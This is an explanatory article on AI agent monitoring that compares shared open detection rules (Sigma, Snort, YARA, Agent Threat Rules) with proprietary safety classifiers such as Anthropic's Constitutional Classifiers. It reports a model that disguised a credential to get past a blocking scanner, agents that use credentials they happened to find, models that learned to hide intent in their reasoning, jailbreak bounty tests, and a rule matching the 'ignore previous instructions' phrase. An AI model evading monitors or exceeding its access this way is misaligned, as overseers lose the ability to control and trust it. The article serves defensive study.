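# Shared open detection rules and proprietary safety classifiers for monitoring AI agents

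## How detection rules, safety classifiers and agent monitors work

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a company's internal services. A tool call is a request to run a tool, together with its arguments. Because a tool call can do damage, such as deleting a database, many operators also run an agent monitor, a second system that inspects the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise an alert or block them.

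People who build agent monitors can use two older technologies, detection rules and safety classifiers. A detection rule is a written pattern that raises an alert when it matches a file, a network packet, a log record or an agent's action. Security teams have written and shared these rules for decades, in open formats such as Snort (for network traffic), YARA and ClamAV signatures (for files) and Sigma (for logs). A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text or actions as harmful or harmless. AI laboratories and security vendors run many of these classifiers, often without letting outsiders inspect them. People disagree about how much agent monitoring should rely on each technology, and how much of either should be public.

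### Detection rules

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, describe a detection rule as a standing query, meaning that software checks every log record in a stream for a pattern in its fields. The records cover events such as program starts, logons and file writes. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers them from across an organisation, runs the rules over them, and puts an alert in an analyst's queue for each match. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, call this the primary way to detect attacks in company networks. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies, often produces too many false alerts to be usable.

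One Sigma rule detects file encoding with certutil, a Windows program for handling certificates. Certutil can also turn any file into plain text, which can help an attacker carry data out of a network. The rule fires when the command line contains the encoding option and either the program's path ends in certutil.exe or the original name stored inside the program file is CertUtil.exe. The rule also includes a permanent identifier, a severity, a label for the attack technique and a warning that legitimate encoding will trigger it too.

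Before a Sigma rule can run, a converter must translate it into the query language of the organisation's SIEM. The rule format exists so that one person can write a pattern and people with different SIEMs can use it.

An ordinary Sigma rule evaluates each record on its own (in 2024, the format gained separate correlation rules that link records), so its text determines whether a given record raises an alert. Anyone who has the text can work out the result without running the rule, which lets both colleagues and attackers review it.

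Rules change after release, often because maintainers add exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting in specified harmless circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a Sigma rule that detected deleted scheduled tasks and fired every time Microsoft's Defender antivirus upgraded itself. In December 2022, a maintainer stopped these false alerts by adding a few lines that excluded machine accounts.

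### Safety classifiers

A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It never receives the written policy behind the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. A newer design takes the policy as input along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict, so the operator can change the policy without retraining the model. In both designs, the knowledge used to classify content is largely stored in trained parameters. People can't tell what the model will flag by reading those parameters, so they have to run it to find out.

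*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares safeguards for robots and other physical agents, using the terms *rule-based* and *model-based*. According to the paper, rules give precise enforcement that people can interpret, but somebody has to design them. Models generalise to varied and implicit risks but require extra computation on every check. The same trade-off would also apply to software agents.

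### What an agent monitor can see

An agent session leaves a record of the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, the files it touches and sometimes its written reasoning. Few monitors take in all of it. Among the open classifiers that *UniGuard* (2026) uses for comparison, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard come from content moderation and judge user inputs and model outputs, while AgentDoG judges a whole trajectory, meaning the full run of messages, actions and results. The monitor in *OSGuard* (2026) is for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and one proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it also returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action.

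Where a monitor sits matters as much as what it takes as input. *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix. He wants the check placed between the agent and its tools, where the model "cannot reason around" it. For each proposed action, the check would test identity, target, data classification and authorisation. Coralogix has a product to sell, but the reasoning holds regardless, because only something outside the model can enforce a boundary described in a prompt.

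Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the most detailed public account of a commercial monitor. Claude Code is a programming agent. When auto mode came out, the agent asked the user before running commands by default, and users accepted 93% of those requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode hands the approvals to software, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A probe scans each tool result for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent and attaches a warning if it finds any. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review, and a classifier checks every other action the agent proposes, including shell commands and web requests.

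That classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hostile text. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the job number from a query or made it up. But when the engineers put the agent's messages and the tool results back in, the classifier did worse on their test of overstepping. Given only the tool calls, it missed the least overstepping but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

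A model's written reasoning is the most revealing material for a monitor, but training can easily make it less reliable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising bad thoughts in training left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

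### Two questions, four cells

A detector can be a written rule or a trained model, and its makers can publish or withhold either kind. All four combinations exist, but the usual comparison of open rules with closed classifiers merges the two distinctions.

Sigma is the standard example of a published written rule. SigmaHQ, the project's main repository, offers more than 3,000 free rules. Public rules have begun to cover agents too. The repository's list of related projects includes Agent Threat Rules, an open format for threats such as prompt injection. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* records that Cisco released Project Quarry, a rule language for multi-step attacks in agent traces, on October 28, 2026. A rule on detection.fyi, a site that mirrors public rules, picks out security alerts in which the suspicious program is an AI coding assistant or was started by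 one.

Some written rules are withheld from the public, such as those in paid signature feeds. According to Emerging Threats' *Frequently Asked Questions*, this division of the security company Proofpoint puts network signatures from the community in a free set and those from Proofpoint's own research in ETPRO, which customers license per sensor.

Trained models can also be open or proprietary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode runs on a closed Anthropic model, and users can access the classifier only through Claude Code.

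| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Sigma rules | ETPRO signature feed |
| Trained model | gpt-oss-safeguard | Claude Code's auto mode classifier |

The open and proprietary categories overlap a little. Anyone who buys an ETPRO licence can read the signatures, and Emerging Threats sells single-sensor licences to researchers. Security Onion's *Managing Rules*, the manual of a network monitoring platform, lists a set of Snort rules that subscribers get immediately and registered users get free after 30 days. The gpt-oss-safeguard model is public, but the policy an operator gives it may be private. Auto mode's model is closed, but users can print its default policy with a single command. That policy has more than twenty block rules, written in ordinary prose, against actions such as disabling logs or mass-deleting cloud storage.

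### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Three numbers measure how well these detectors work. Recall is the share of harmful cases the detector catches, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the detector and the kind of material it checks, while precision also depends heavily on how rare harm is.

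Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the day's roughly 1,009 alerts are correct, a precision of just under 0.9%, so an analyst would open about 112 alerts for each real one. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%, and the rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009% for half the alerts to be correct.

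Harm that rare is realistic. Uetz and colleagues tested their detector on data with about 145,000 harmless events for every malicious one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, so precision depends on whether those matches count as correct.

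How much low precision matters depends on what an alert triggers. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. At the example's harm rate and the 83% recall from one of Anthropic's tests, precision would still be only about 2%. But no analyst has to read those alerts, because the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way. Control passes to a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

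A classifier's false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per session. *AgentDoG* (2026) compared general-purpose classifiers on long sessions by running them on each turn and labelling the whole session unsafe if any turn was flagged. Under this method, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate per turn would flag about 40% of harmless 50-turn sessions if its errors were independent (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39).

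A classifier's recall on one test does not reliably predict its recall on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, with false positive rates of 9% and 10% respectively. A classifier built to detect harmful content recognises only some of the ways an agent can break policy. The auto mode classifier's recall also varied. It caught 83% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped and about 94% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Anthropic reports that a later version caught 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. The 83% figure is probably the most informative of these because the cases are real, but with only 52 cases, a few different outcomes would change it considerably.

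### Three kinds of adversary

A monitor may need to detect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, a file or anything else the agent will read. It may also need to detect misuse, in which a user asks the agent for something harmful, or cases where the agent itself acts against its instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its plans for guidance on AI incidents, with one stream of work for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction.

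The word "adversary" is too strong for much of what agents do wrong. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour (the agent uses a credential it happened to find) and honest mistakes (it takes a shared resource for a test one) from true misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not then see true misalignment in practice. A case in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is harder to classify. During a task, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked an internal model. The model disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it, and stated in its comments and its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the entire trajectory, because each step could look acceptable on its own.

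The outsider, the user and the agent could all read a public rule. The outsider needs only a web browser, but to evade detection on purpose must also guess correctly which rules the target runs. The user can read the same repository, and perhaps the copy installed at work. An agent can read the rule if it has web access or can open the folder where the rules are stored, and it may have seen the text in training. Evasion is also possible without reading the rule. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had seen the scanner's rules; it learned enough from being blocked once. Uetz and colleagues also count it as evasion when someone who doesn't know a rule exists performs a variant that the rule misses, which is how an overeager or mistaken agent would usually avoid detection.

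### The dispute

Supporters of shared public rules argue that defenders do better when anyone can read, test, correct and reuse the detection patterns they rely on. Supporters of private classifiers argue that agents cause harm in too many ways for written patterns to cover, and that a detector stays effective longer when attackers cannot study a copy of it. The two sides disagree about what attackers gain from reading the rules, what a written rule can detect in an agent's behaviour, who pays to keep detections current, and how well public rules and private classifiers work together.

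## The case for shared, public detection rules

People have argued for public detection rules for more than 25 years, mostly in the manuals and project pages of free security software. Roesch (1999) introduced Snort, a small program that watches network traffic for attacks. Commercial equivalents cost from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and their vendors could be slow to release patterns for new attacks. Snort was free, and its rule language was simple enough that a network administrator could write a missing pattern in minutes and share it. YARA and ClamAV do something similar for files, and Sigma does it for logs. Agent Threat Rules (ATR), which first appeared in 2026, is an attempt to do it for AI agents.

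Much of the argument depends on what a reader can learn from a published rule, and that differs a good deal between the formats.

### Snort, YARA and ClamAV

A Snort rule consists of a header and a set of options. One of Roesch's examples detects attempts to reach PHF, a script on 1990s web servers with a well-known security hole. Its header, `alert tcp any any -> 10.1.1.0/24 80`, sets the rule to raise an alert about TCP traffic from any address and port to port 80, the usual port for web pages, on any machine whose address begins with 10.1.1. In the options, which follow in brackets, `content: "/cgi-bin/phf"` is the text to look for inside the packet, and `msg: "PHF probe!"` is the message sent with the alert. A packet has to pass every test in a rule to match it.

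To write a rule for a new attack, Roesch would run the attack on a test network, have Snort record the traffic, and look for a run of bytes distinctive enough to identify it. He warned against making the pattern too exact, because a rule that looks for those bytes in only one part of the packet can miss the same attack when the bytes appear slightly later.

The 1999 program had fourteen options. The current version, Snort 3, has many more, and Snort (2022) announced a guide with a separate page for each. Rule writers can now leave out the addresses and ports. In one Cisco example, the header contains only the action and the web protocol, and the options limit the search to the address of the requested page. Cisco's research group, Talos, writes the official rules (Snort, *What is the role of Talos?*). Talos also releases a free community set with rules from outside contributors, usually on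 Tuesdays and Thursdays (Munshaw, 2022, *Changes to the community rule release schedule*).

Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal, a service that scans files people upload, developed YARA for malware research, to describe particular strains or whole families of malicious programs, according to ThreatDown's *Explained*. A typical YARA rule has a `strings` section, which lists and names pieces of text or sequences of bytes, and a `condition` section, which defines which combination of them counts as a match. For example, the guide *YARA* includes a rule named silent_banker that lists two byte sequences and a jumble of 26 capital letters, and matches any file containing at least one of the three. Whereas a Snort rule always combines its tests with "and", a YARA rule lets its writer choose the logic. Changing silent_banker's condition to require two of the three strings would make the rule stricter.

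Text strings in YARA rules are case-sensitive unless the rule's author adds the `nocase` modifier, as YARA's documentation explains. Development has moved to YARA-X, a complete rewrite that became stable in June 2025. The original YARA now gets only security fixes, according to Portland State University's *YARA and YARA-X*.

ClamAV, a free antivirus engine, has two main kinds of signature. A hash-based signature is a short code computed from the contents of one exact file. The scanner computes the code for each file it checks and looks it up in a list. This almost never causes a false alarm, but changing a single byte of the file changes the code, so the signature no longer matches. A content-based signature describes bytes that a file must contain, and a logical signature combines several such descriptions so that it can cover a large group of related files.

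The content-based share of ClamAV's database of recent threats rose from about 0.25% in October 2017 to about 5% in December 2020. ClamAV (2021) reported that the database grew over that period from around 4,000 content-based signatures and more than 1.6 million hashes to over 220,000 signatures and over 4 million hashes. Talos had improved its tools for creating and testing signatures automatically. Loading all of ClamAV's signatures had also come to require more than a gigabyte of memory, and the team began to retire older ones that had caught few or no files in real use.

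All of this reaches users through a program called FreshClam. It looks up the latest version numbers in a small public record and downloads only the lines that have changed since the copy on disk. It then verifies the digital signature and loads the new database as a test before replacing the old one. The ClamAV team usually updates the database once or twice a day. Anyone who can't wait can save their own signature as a text file in the same folder, and the scanner will load it with the official ones.

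### One Sigma rule, line by line

Florian Roth and Thomas Patzke released Sigma in 2017, inspired by the existing standards for network traffic and malware, according to Panther's *Sigma Rules*. SigmaHQ says that everyone collects logs, and that analysts everywhere read the same white papers and blog posts and build their own searches from them. Some of those searches are very good, but analysts had no standard format for sharing them. Roth (2018) demonstrates the intended routine in *How to Write Sigma Rules*. He writes a rule for the temporary files that a password-stealing tool leaves behind, then converts it with one command into a query for Splunk, a commercial SIEM. The rule is then ready to submit to the public repository for review.

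The certutil rule, which Dhananjeyan and Kumaran print with notes, is worth reading closely because it is short and has most of the usual parts.

The `title` and `description` lines give the rule's purpose, detecting file encoding with certutil. Maintainers sometimes rename or move rule files, so anyone following a rule over the years has to use the permanent identifier in the `id` line. The `tags` lines refer to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the non-profit MITRE maintains. One tag gives the attacker's aim, defence evasion, and the other gives the method, technique T1027, which covers obfuscated files. MITRE has since renamed that aim "Stealth", and SigmaHQ updated the tags across its whole collection on April 29, 2026.

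The next section, `logsource`, sets the category to `process_creation` and the product to `windows`, which restricts the rule to records of programs starting on Windows. Nothing certutil does after it starts can trigger the rule, and neither can anything on a Linux machine.

The `detection` block does the matching and has two named parts. `selection_img` is a list of two tests: `Image|endswith: '\certutil.exe'` checks whether the program's path ends in that file name, and `OriginalFileName: 'CertUtil.exe'` checks the name Microsoft stored inside the file. `selection_cli` has one test, `CommandLine|contains|windash: '-encode'`, which looks for the encoding option in the command. `windash` extends the match to the other characters, such as a slash, that Windows programs accept in place of a hyphen.

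Sigma works out the logic from the layout. Items in a list are alternatives, so either test in `selection_img` is enough. The last line of the block, `condition: all of selection_*`, then requires every part whose name begins with `selection_`. If P1 is the test on the path, P2 the test on the stored name and P3 the test on the command, the rule comes to (P1 OR P2) AND P3. In four typical cases, that logic gives these results:

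| What happened | P1: path | P2: stored name | P3: encoding option | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone encodes a file with certutil | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone encodes a file with a renamed copy of certutil | no | yes | yes | yes |
| An administrator inspects a certificate with certutil | yes | yes | no | no |
| A different program runs with an option called `-encode` | no | no | yes | no |

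The second row is the reason for P2. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), from the makers of a tool for investigating compromised computers, points out that a rule which relies on a default name is trivial to bypass. An experienced author therefore adds the stored name, which stays the same when someone renames the file. But the log includes the stored name only if the machine runs a tool that collects it, such as Microsoft's Sysmon. How well a public rule works therefore depends partly on each machine's logging setup, which the rule's author never sees.

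Two fields follow the detection block: `falsepositives`, which contains the warning about legitimate encoding, and `level`, which is set to medium. The rule can't distinguish a thief from an administrator who encodes a file for a good reason, because the record of a program starting looks the same in both cases.

### Agent Threat Rules

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) applies this approach to what an agent reads and does. According to the project's description, a new format is needed because Sigma has no built-in way to refer to a model's input and output or to the arguments of a tool call, and YARA deals with files, not with events while an agent is running. Lists of AI risks, such as those from the security foundation OWASP, name the dangers but contain nothing a program can execute.

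An ATR rule, like a Sigma rule, is a YAML document, a text file of named fields that both people and programs can read. It has to follow a schema, a machine-readable description of which fields a rule must contain and what may go in them, so a program can reject a malformed rule before anyone relies on it. The schema has its own version numbers. According to the Agent Threat Rules page for developers, the maintainers promise not to remove or rename a field without a new major version, and to support both the old and new versions for at least six months.

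The project's sample rule, ATR-2026-00001, has high severity and a single condition. The condition checks the `content` field against a regular expression, a notation for text patterns, that matches the stock phrase attackers use to tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. The rule also includes two test cases. A sentence containing that phrase must trigger the rule, and "Please ignore the typo in my previous message" must not.

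Each rule also declares what kind of material it applies to. The sample rule applies to exchanges over MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Other rules apply to skills, which are files of written instructions that give an agent a new ability. An engine must never run a skill rule on an MCP exchange, or an MCP rule on a skill. A condition can also target a specific part of the material, such as the model's input or output, the arguments of a tool call or the agent's configuration. The location of text matters more for agents than it did for log records, because a shell command in a user's request may be exactly what the user wants the agent to run, while the same command hidden in a web page the agent has fetched is probably an attack. InnerWarden, a separate project with 71 rules in a similar format, has separate fields for user input, tool arguments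 and tool responses, plus one that covers everything.

Every rule must include test cases. An experimental rule needs at least one example that should match and one that shouldn't, and a stable rule needs at least five of each. A single command runs them all. The tests are probably the format's most useful addition because running them shows when an edit has broken an old detection, but they don't measure how much the rules miss. In Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, the maintainer, Adam Lin, acknowledged that the rules caught nothing in two public collections of reworded attacks, although every rule had passed its own tests.

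A reference engine written in TypeScript evaluates the rules, as does a smaller one in Python. Anyone may write another if it handles every field in the schema, skips drafts and withdrawn rules unless the user asks for them, and reports the rule's identifier and severity with every match. The Python engine checks text patterns in one event at a time and can't follow a sequence of actions, according to its page at Agent Threat Rules. The project's files list the licence as MIT, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, a catalogue entry from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists it as Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive.

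By mid-June 2026, ATR had reached version 3.5.0 and 652 rules, about a third of them for prompt injection. The rule specification is numbered separately, at 3.0.0-alpha.1, and the maintainers still label it a working draft. The collection grows in bursts. Snyk's package-health page, *agent-threat-rules*, lists 464 rules for the June 11 release, so the project added almost 190 in less than a week. The project doesn't expect volunteers to write that many by hand. Agent Threat Rules' *Contribute* describes a process in which a language model analyses a new attack and drafts a rule and its test cases, then people review the draft and the software checks its precision.

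Version 3.5.0 also sorted the rules into three lanes. The `enforce` lane is for automatic blocking and uses only stable rules, the `alert` lane is for sending matches to an analyst, and the default `hunt` lane uses all rules except withdrawn ones. The project puts the false positive rate at about 0.24% for `enforce` and 9% for `hunt`. In the `enforce` lane, a match also has to pass a second check that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers a trained model uses to represent the meaning of a text. The open rule set therefore includes a small part of the technology behind classifiers, and a reader can't fully predict from the text of the rules what this lane will block.

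### Five premises

Anyone can inspect an open rule before using it, whereas the buyer of a closed product has to test it from the outside or take its coverage on trust. Outsiders can also examine a whole collection of open rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran reviewed SigmaHQ's rules and found that they covered 329 ATT&CK techniques, 84 of them with just one rule, so a fault in that rule could leave the technique uncovered. They also found mistakes, such as a rule about failed access to the database of Windows services that was tagged as a different behaviour. Everything they needed, including nine years of revisions, was in the public repository.

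Publication doesn't always make a detection readable, though. Besides ordinary text rules, Cisco's *Intrusion Rule Types* lists shared object rules, which Talos supplies as compiled code. ClamAV also has compiled signatures. Its databases are easy to unpack with a command Kojm documented in 2004, but they contain mostly hashes, which don't show why a file was dangerous. Sigma, YARA and most ATR rules are easier to understand than open antivirus signatures. Attackers can read the same text, however, and test attacks against it in private.

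The case also rests on the premise that one author's work can protect many people. Roesch gives the example of an attack that could cut machines off from their network. Snort users published rules for it the day it was announced. ClamAV's daily signatures go to tens of millions of devices. ATR's maintainers offer a case from May 2026, when a Microsoft coding agent proposed tests for two newly disclosed flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents. ATR released two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, and every project that uses the collection could get them with its next update. Those rules matched only two of the four tests, so the quick release sacrificed some coverage. But without shared rules, each company would have had to notice the flaws, understand them and write its own patterns, while thousands of others did the same work. Because none of the people who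 benefit has to contribute anything, it remains unclear who will keep the rules current.

Supporters also say that outsiders correct errors. SigmaHQ has a form for reporting false positives, for people who don't have time to write a fix. ClamAV asks users to submit malicious files it missed. ATR calls a report of a way around a rule the most valuable contribution anyone can make. The reporter gives the rule's identifier, the input that got past it and an explanation, which the project estimates takes about 15 minutes. Each confirmed report becomes a permanent test case, and a confirmed false positive becomes an example that the rule must not flag. With a shared rule, the correction also reaches everybody who updates, including people who never noticed the problem. However, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers narrow rules far more often than they widen them again. This happens because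 false alerts annoy people every day, while a missed attack may go unnoticed.

Shared rules also let an analyst see why an alert fired. Snort sends the message written in the rule, YARA can print the strings it found, and VirusTotal's file reports show which public Sigma rules a sample matched. An analyst who gets an alert from the certutil rule can look up its three tests, see which ones the record satisfied, and read the rule's note on harmless causes. The reason given by a written rule is the actual cause of the alert, whereas the explanations that some trained classifiers produce are more model output and may not describe what led to the verdict. A reliable reason could be especially useful for agents, since a developer whose agent keeps getting blocked needs to know exactly what to change. But a rule explains only why it matched, and a harmful action that resembles no written pattern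 produces neither an alert nor a reason.

The last premise is that shared rules make organisations less dependent on vendors. An organisation that has written its detections in one company's query language has to rewrite them when it changes products, whereas Sigma rules can be converted again. Formats have also spread beyond their original programs. ClamAV accepts YARA rules, and Suricata's *Rules Format* describes rules with the same action, header and options as Snort's, although a different organisation develops Suricata. ATR can export its patterns to Splunk and Elastic, and the front page of Agent Threat Rules promises "No lock-in". In a funding request on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, ATR's maintainer argues that an open standard has to establish itself before commercial vendors split the field between them.

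Open projects may also split the shared rule format. Townsend (2026) reports in *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* that Cisco's Quarry is a separate rule language, and InnerWarden's rules use somewhat different fields from ATR's. Converting a rule also doesn't make it fully portable. According to Velociraptor (2023), products rename and transform log fields with little documentation, so even a specialist may have to read the source code to find out what a converted Sigma rule will match.

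## The case for private vendor classifiers

AI companies make the case for closed classifiers in research papers, product announcements and system cards, the reports they publish with new models to describe tests and safeguards. They argue that people can ask for the same dangerous help in any language and any number of wordings, so nobody can write a detection pattern for every version, but a trained model can learn what the versions have in common. The companies add that they see misuse outsiders never see, that they can correct a safeguard for all their customers at once, and that attackers could practise on a published classifier.

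Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best-documented example. They protect Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. The versions described in Anthropic's papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is one that works on most questions in such an area.

### How a safety classifier is made

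The method begins with a written policy, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) calls a constitution. The constitution defines both harmful and permissible content. It includes permissible content because a classifier trained only on harmful examples about chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

Next, a language model writes example requests and answers based on the constitution. The team adds altered copies, so that the same content appears in many forms, and large pools of harmless text. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

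Training starts from an existing language model, usually a small one because it will have to check a lot of text. It adjusts the model's parameters until the model scores the harmful examples high and the harmless ones low.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to the 2025 system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They usually set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. With 100,000 conversations, they would rank them by score and set the threshold just below the hundredth highest. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, and lowering it would stop more attacks but also refuse more ordinary users.

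Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that scored the answer as the model produced it, so that it could cut the answer off partway. The post *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against this system in automated tests. But the system increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

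A monitor for tool calls can follow the same steps, with proposed actions instead of questions and answers. Classifiers that take the policy as input skip the training on labelled examples.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. The first classifier could miss a harmful request that an attacker scattered through harmless material, and the second could miss a disguised answer because it never received the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model had to score every part of every answer.

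To bring the cost down, they first put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the expensive one. They then replaced the cheap classifier with something cheaper still, a linear probe. As Claude processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

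p = σ(w · a + b)

*a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

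Training the probe was harder than running it. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that shared opening. The team therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusually high score couldn't stop an answer.

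In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two raw scores, meaning the scores before σ converts them to probabilities:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a raw score of 2, or a probability of 88%, and the classifier gives −3, or about 5%. The combined score is −0.25, so the classifier lowers the probability from the probe's 88% to 44%. Combining them works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

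Anthropic tested each design through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Participants looked for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items as an unprotected model's answer, and an attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

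| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, relative to first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute use. In the paper's own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the final one. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The abstract and introduction emphasise a larger drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

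The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because the counts are small. If it had been no stronger than the first design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none (assuming independent attempts). The team also changed the questions and the bounty's rules between rounds. Still, no participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

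Bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A clean bounty result therefore doesn't rule out that a better-equipped attacker could succeed.

Other laboratories use similar layers. OpenAI's safeguards first run a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology, and only then run one that needs more compute. Google DeepMind has deployed cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

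### Generalising to new wordings

Builders argue first that a classifier can recognise attacks unlike those in its training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used in training. Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than particular phrases, although the attackers were not adapting to it. In earlier work on low-compute classifiers, Anthropic warned against relying on results from such fixed collections before people have attacked the new system directly.

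All of those attacks concerned weapons. Llama Guard 3 had much lower recall on prompt injections, and a weapons classifier would probably also struggle to detect an agent deleting the wrong database. Classifiers generalise more easily to new wordings than to new kinds of harm, and agent monitors need to do both.

### Learning from private traffic

The second premise is that a company handling millions of conversations sees misuse that no public project could observe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared some of it with authorities and other companies.

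*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a newer way to search that traffic with less compute, in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns the kind of harm involved, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

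Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. This directly supports the premise, since nobody could have found those cases without access to the conversations. The 78% figure is harder to interpret because it measures agreement with another of Anthropic's classifiers, and misuse that both classifiers miss doesn't lower it.

Private traffic has so far mattered less for training than one might expect. The Constitutional Classifiers are trained mainly on synthetic examples, which a well-funded public project could also generate, and Cunningham and colleagues list training data closer to real traffic as a future improvement. Some business customers also forbid Anthropic to retain their conversations. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the company has begun testing a system for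 these customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

### Fast and quiet changes

A vendor that runs a classifier on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. Users of a public rule set have to download each update, and attackers can read the changes.

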